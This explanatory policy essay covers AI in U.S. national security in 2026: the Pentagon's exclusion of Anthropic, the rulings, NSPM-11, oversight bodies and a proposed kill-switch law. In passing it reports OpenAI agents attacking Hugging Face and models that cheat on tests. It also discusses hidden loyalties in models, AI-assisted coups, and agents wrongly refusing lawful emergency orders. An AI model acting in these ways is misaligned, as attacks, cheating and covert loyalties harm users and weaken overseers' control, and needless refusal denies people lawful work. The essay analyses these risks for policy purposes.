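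Congress has so far paid more attention to developers. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president asked that policymakers have "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Much of that information now comes from companies that choose to disclose it, as Anthropic did when it told agencies what Claude had done on their websites.

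## Who can restrict the model and who checks the agency

Some AI companies try to limit what an agency may do with their models by writing conditions into the contract or building them into the model. In 2026, a dispute over two such conditions led the Defense Department to exclude Anthropic as a national security risk, although military and intelligence agencies had used its models since 2024.

### Anthropic's two conditions

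By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a machine choose and kill targets without a person deciding. Both limits existed only in the contract. If an office had used Claude Gov to track protesters, Anthropic could not have stopped it and probably would not have known.

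The department had accepted such terms for two years, and its security agency had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. But in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI service contracts.

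Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that the department's other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential to national defense in the other.

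Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no role in weapons or surveillance policy complied within days. GSA removed Claude from USAi, the Treasury ended all use, and Veterans Affairs suspended access.

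The formal designation followed on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

### Two courts and two laws

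The department used two supply chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in California on August 27 and lost in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on September 25. The most detailed account of the second ruling is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
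| Anthropic's control | It cannot alter a deployed model | It shapes each new version through training |
| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice | The government had to give notice first | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The department, by two votes to one |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, but it held that the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act reaches further. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Act's definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it cannot interfere with deployed models, but Katsas replied that the department will need newer models and cannot rely on systems "trapped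 in amber".

The majority's best argument is that a company that cannot change the department's current copy of a model still decides how to train the next one. But this is true of every AI company the department buys from. The department also tests each new version before using it, so it could reject one that behaved worse.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms "or risk being designated a national security threat". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

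The courts disagree more directly on motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term. In California, Judge Rita Lin pointed to Michael's memo, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The refusal explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to bar military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban that neither supply chain law appears to authorize.

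Lin did not require the department to buy from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, likewise argued at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May that a department that distrusts a model can simply stop doing business with its maker. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had to act quickly.

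On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree. That forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, which is weak evidence.

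For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the department may bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. The California ruling was still in effect after the D.C. Circuit's decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Civilian agencies can therefore probably use Claude again, though none has to. Lin also cited news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force.

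### What NSPM-11 requires

On June 5, 2026, with both cases pending, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for defense, intelligence and other national security work. The White House built it on four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies should get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source AI from varied suppliers, and build their own only where those do not fit.
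- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable it, or alter it without government approval.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The assurance rule covers any capability that a company or an adversary has to prevent a system's use. Agencies must enforce the rule through contract clauses or other means.

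Claude Gov appears to have met this standard already, because Anthropic could not access a deployed copy. It is less clear whether the rule also forbids contract terms that restrict use. Such a term does not physically prevent use, but a company could ask a court to enforce it, and officials could regard that as a capability to prevent use. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause settles the question for the Defense Department.

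The memorandum also requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the four pillars. This requirement covers their work as subcontractors too. An agency can terminate for default, which means the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Nguyen and Horowitz describe termination as the "backstop" for the ban on kill switches. It is a weak backstop in an emergency, because canceling a contract does not restore a model that a vendor has switched off.

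An agency head may grant exceptions of up to one year, such as for an urgent operation or testing. The head must personally report each exception within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers. NSPM-11 does not require a report to Congress or a public summary, although civilian agencies must publish summaries when they waive AI safeguards.

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* attributes "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single vendors to the older document. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The framework accompanying NSM-25 banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. NSPM-11 prohibits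 "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but leaves the meaning of that phrase to existing law.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service". That is harsh, since the memorandum does make named officials responsible. But it also states that nobody can enforce it against the government in court, so anyone an agency watched unlawfully would have to rely on another law.

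### Conditions that the government sets

Agencies also impose conditions on vendors. A July 2025 executive order told them to avoid models with ideological biases. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, implemented the order that December. Under the memorandum, agencies should buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking," which includes acknowledging uncertainty.

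Most people would want both qualities in a benefits chatbot. But neutrality is hard to test because people disagree about which answers are neutral. A vendor that fears losing a contract may also train its model toward the views of whoever is in office. The memorandum relies mainly on documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy, which is where AI companies set out conditions like Anthropic's.

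GSA's contract clause on language models overrides conflicting vendor terms, so a company that sells through GSA cannot rely on its standard use policy to bind an agency. The company must negotiate any limits it considers important.

### The government's argument

The case against vendor conditions rests on three premises. The first is that elected officials and their appointees should decide which lawful uses of force and surveillance the country needs, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. President Trump made this argument when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

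A seller's refusal does not take the decision away from officials. The department remained free to buy a different model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument that it does is stronger if every leading company insists on the same condition, because the government could then lose a lawful capability without any public vote. That was not the case in 2026, when the department soon had agreements with eight companies.

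The second premise is that a supplier must not hold a veto over operations. Michael supported it with two episodes. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time when it needed an exception to a condition. He argued that a commander whose ship faced incoming missiles at 3 a.m. should not have to wait for a company to answer the phone. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

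There is little evidence of an actual veto. Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its use policy, or had done anything to stop the operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. The phone call, if Michael described it correctly, would have been a way to relax a limit that Anthropic could not enforce. It was still a poor proposal for an emergency, and the parties could have agreed on exceptions in advance instead.

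The third premise is that missions need certainty, so a planner who builds a system around Claude needs to know that Anthropic will not object to its use during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

But removing the condition does not make the model more predictable. If Claude confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier, a contract that permits autonomous attacks allows that mistake to lead to an attack. The government's response also created uncertainty. Trade associations told the court that contractors faced a "compliance crisis" because they did not know what to do with products that already contained Anthropic's work.

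### The vendors' argument

Anthropic's first argument was that a model's maker knows the model's limits. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the proposed conditions came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company has seen Claude fail on many more tasks than any agency has.

This is a good reason to listen to the maker, but a weaker reason to give it the final decision. The department knows far more about weapons than Anthropic does, and it can test the model under conditions that Anthropic cannot reproduce. A drug company has to disclose a medicine's dangers, but a doctor may still prescribe it for a use the label does not mention. If Anthropic were concerned only about reliability, a limit that ended once Claude passed a published test would address that concern better than an open-ended ban.

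The next premise is that the law lags behind the technology. Anthropic believed that AI changes surveillance "in ways existing law was not written to address", according to the close paraphrase in Lin's order. American agencies can, for example, buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could once use this data to follow a few dozen people. An AI agent could combine it with public posts to profile everyone who attended a protest, and each purchase might still be lawful.

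Even people who share this worry may doubt that a company should fill the gap. A company's conditions bind only its customers, and it can change them at any time. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security work. A rule from Congress would cover every model and every agency, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. Until Congress acts, though, there may be no limit in practice if vendors don't set one.

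The final premise is that some uses are too dangerous even when they are legal. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The strongest objection is that, after a refusal, the department may turn to a less reliable model instead of giving up the use. In tests, Gray Swan found enormous differences in how often models from GenAI.mil's suppliers cheat, so a careful company's departure could leave the military with worse tools.

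The objection that another company would step in could excuse suppliers of almost anything, since a replacement can usually be found. It also leaves out the delay and publicity that a refusal causes. But the 2026 dispute supports part of it, because the department moved most of its classified work to other companies' models within months.

OpenAI instead relied on its own safety software and security-cleared staff to monitor compliance with the limits in its agreement. Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was criticizing a competitor that had just won the business. OpenAI's arrangement at least gives the vendor a way to detect violations, which Anthropic's contract did not.

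On balance, the government has the better claim to decide on restrictions, although vendors have better evidence about their models' faults. A sensible contract would let officials decide but require them to record their reasons whenever they override a vendor's written warning. An inspector could later compare that record with what happened.

### Who would notice unlawful use

Suppose an intelligence office buys location data and tells an AI agent on a Secret network to list everyone who attended three protests. Anthropic's old terms would probably have forbidden this, but the company would not have seen it happen. The terms might still have given an objecting employee a written rule to cite. Without them, catching the misuse depends on outside bodies.

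| Body | What it can see | Main limit on classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Classified briefings, budgets and documents it demands | It often has to know what to ask, and few staff have the clearances |
| Inspectors general | Files, logs and staff inside the agency | Some agency heads can block an inquiry, and the president can dismiss them |
| GAO | Records and systems across many agencies | It cannot sue for records of designated foreign intelligence work |
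| Courts | Whatever the parties must produce | Somebody with a right to sue has to learn of the harm |
| Public inventories | Short descriptions of AI uses | They omit defense and intelligence uses |

An inspector general is the official most likely to find the protest list, because that office can read the agent's instructions and question the person who wrote them. The inspector general can find it only if the log still exists. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry by the department's inspector general on certain national security grounds, but must give Congress the reasons. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

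Congress has more power, since it can cut off money, compel testimony and change the law, but it has less information. In the Anthropic case, the supply chain law required Hegseth to notify several committees, and he did. Lin found that his letters did not describe any less drastic measures the department had considered, so members could not tell from them whether it had looked for an alternative. After NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. As a member of the minority, she cannot schedule those hearings herself.

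GAO's reports are usually public and often specific, as its findings on the Defense Department's AI office showed. GAO can examine whether a department has rules and follows them, but it is much less likely to come across a single AI agent's task inside an intelligence agency.

The people on the protest list would struggle to sue because they would not know the list existed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them or was certain to. A vendor is better placed to sue, as Anthropic was, because it knew what the government had done to it and could pay for lawyers. Its lawsuit made public the emails and the memo behind the designation, and most of what outsiders know about how the Pentagon made that decision comes from the case.

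Even a vendor may be unable to get a supply chain decision reviewed. Lawfare discusses a provision that bars GAO and federal courts from reviewing the action in a bid protest if the government limits disclosure of the decision. Lawfare argues that Anthropic had several ways around the provision. A small company with less money might not have tried them.

These bodies also work slowly. An inspector general's report can take a year, while an AI agent could compile the protest list in an afternoon and update it every day. Outside oversight can punish and deter misuse, but preventing it requires someone inside the agency who can refuse.

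### Can an agent refuse an unlawful order?

Officials and soldiers have traditionally provided some resistance to government abuse. A government that wants to do something plainly illegal on a large scale needs many people to carry it out, and any of them may refuse, resign or tell a reporter. If AI agents do the work, a few leaders may need nobody else's cooperation.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and a colleague, warns of "AI henchmen", agents that obey their principals even when an order is illegal and may help to hide the crime. It proposes designing agents to refuse actions that would break important laws, much as the law expects human officials to do. The law could impose duties on these agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights, and could require agencies to use only law-following agents in sensitive roles.

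Replacing clerks with copies of one model could weaken the check that clerks provide by refusing orders. Suppose an official orders 50 clerks to stop payments to everyone who signed a petition, and each clerk has an independent 5% chance of refusing and reporting the order. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Now suppose 50 copies of one model do the work, and there is a 5% chance that the model's training leads it to refuse this order. The copies will tend to decide alike, so the chance of any refusal stays close to 5%. The official can also reword the order and try again with copies that have no memory of the first attempt.

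Real clerks are not independent either. They share a boss, fear for their jobs and watch what their colleagues do, so 92% is too optimistic. Many officials have also carried out terrible orders. American civil servants and soldiers interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, with little open refusal. Comparisons between AI agents and people should use the people who actually staff agencies, most of whom go along with most orders.

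In principle, training could make models refuse clearly illegal orders much more reliably than frightened employees do. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the Hugging Face attack, though many others took part. Agents also leave logs, and an official who has to type an unlawful order creates evidence that a spoken order would not.

The harder problem is who defines "unlawful". If the vendor defines it during training, the vendor regains through the model the influence that the government removed from the contract, and the agent could refuse a lawful but unusual order in an emergency. If the agency defines it, the official who wants the protest list may tell the agent that the list is legal. The best compromise is probably a short set of clear prohibitions that Congress or a court has approved, with tests that someone outside the agency runs before deployment.

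An agent also depends on the facts it receives. Searching a person's messages may be legal only with a court order. If the agent receives only a ticked box marked "order obtained", it cannot detect a false entry. To catch this, the software would have to check the order against the court's own records, which takes more work than training the model to request confirmation.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies a similar concern to the seizure of power. It describes three dangers: AI workers loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into a model, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Its proposed remedies include rules against helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared control of military AI.

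Coups require force, and an office agent that edits files commands no troops. Most soldiers are still human and could refuse to take part. Autonomous weapons would weaken that safeguard, which gives Anthropic's second condition a purpose beyond concern about its model's reliability. NSPM-11 ordered the Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year, so the extent of human control over such weapons could change without a vote in Congress.

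Hidden loyalties matter even in office work. An AI agent that secretly favored one party could lose grant applications from that party's opponents. An agency's usual tests would probably miss this unless they compared applications that were identical except for the applicant.

Agencies can preserve some of the old check without waiting for law-following models. They can require two officials from different offices to approve any action that affects more than, say, 1,000 people, and let either official report it to the inspector general. The petition order would then need at least one more willing participant. Two officials are far fewer than 50, but they can disagree with each other, which 50 copies of a model cannot do.

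### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. It does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The requirement is reasonable for a public chatbot. If thousands of agents start attacking websites, their developer should be able to stop them quickly. But a switch helps only if someone knows it is needed, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until days after it began.

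The bill conflicts with NSPM-11's rule against disabling AI. Congress could reconcile the two by deciding who can disable a model. The developer could disable services on its own computers, while an agency could disable an isolated copy that the developer cannot reach. That would also fit NSPM-11's requirement that AI be controllable.

An agency can use a shutoff switch to stop an AI agent that malfunctions, but the switch offers no protection when the agent is following an official's unlawful orders, because that official may also control the switch. To cover that case, the law would have to give a second person, such as the inspector general, the authority to order a pause and enough access to know when one is necessary.
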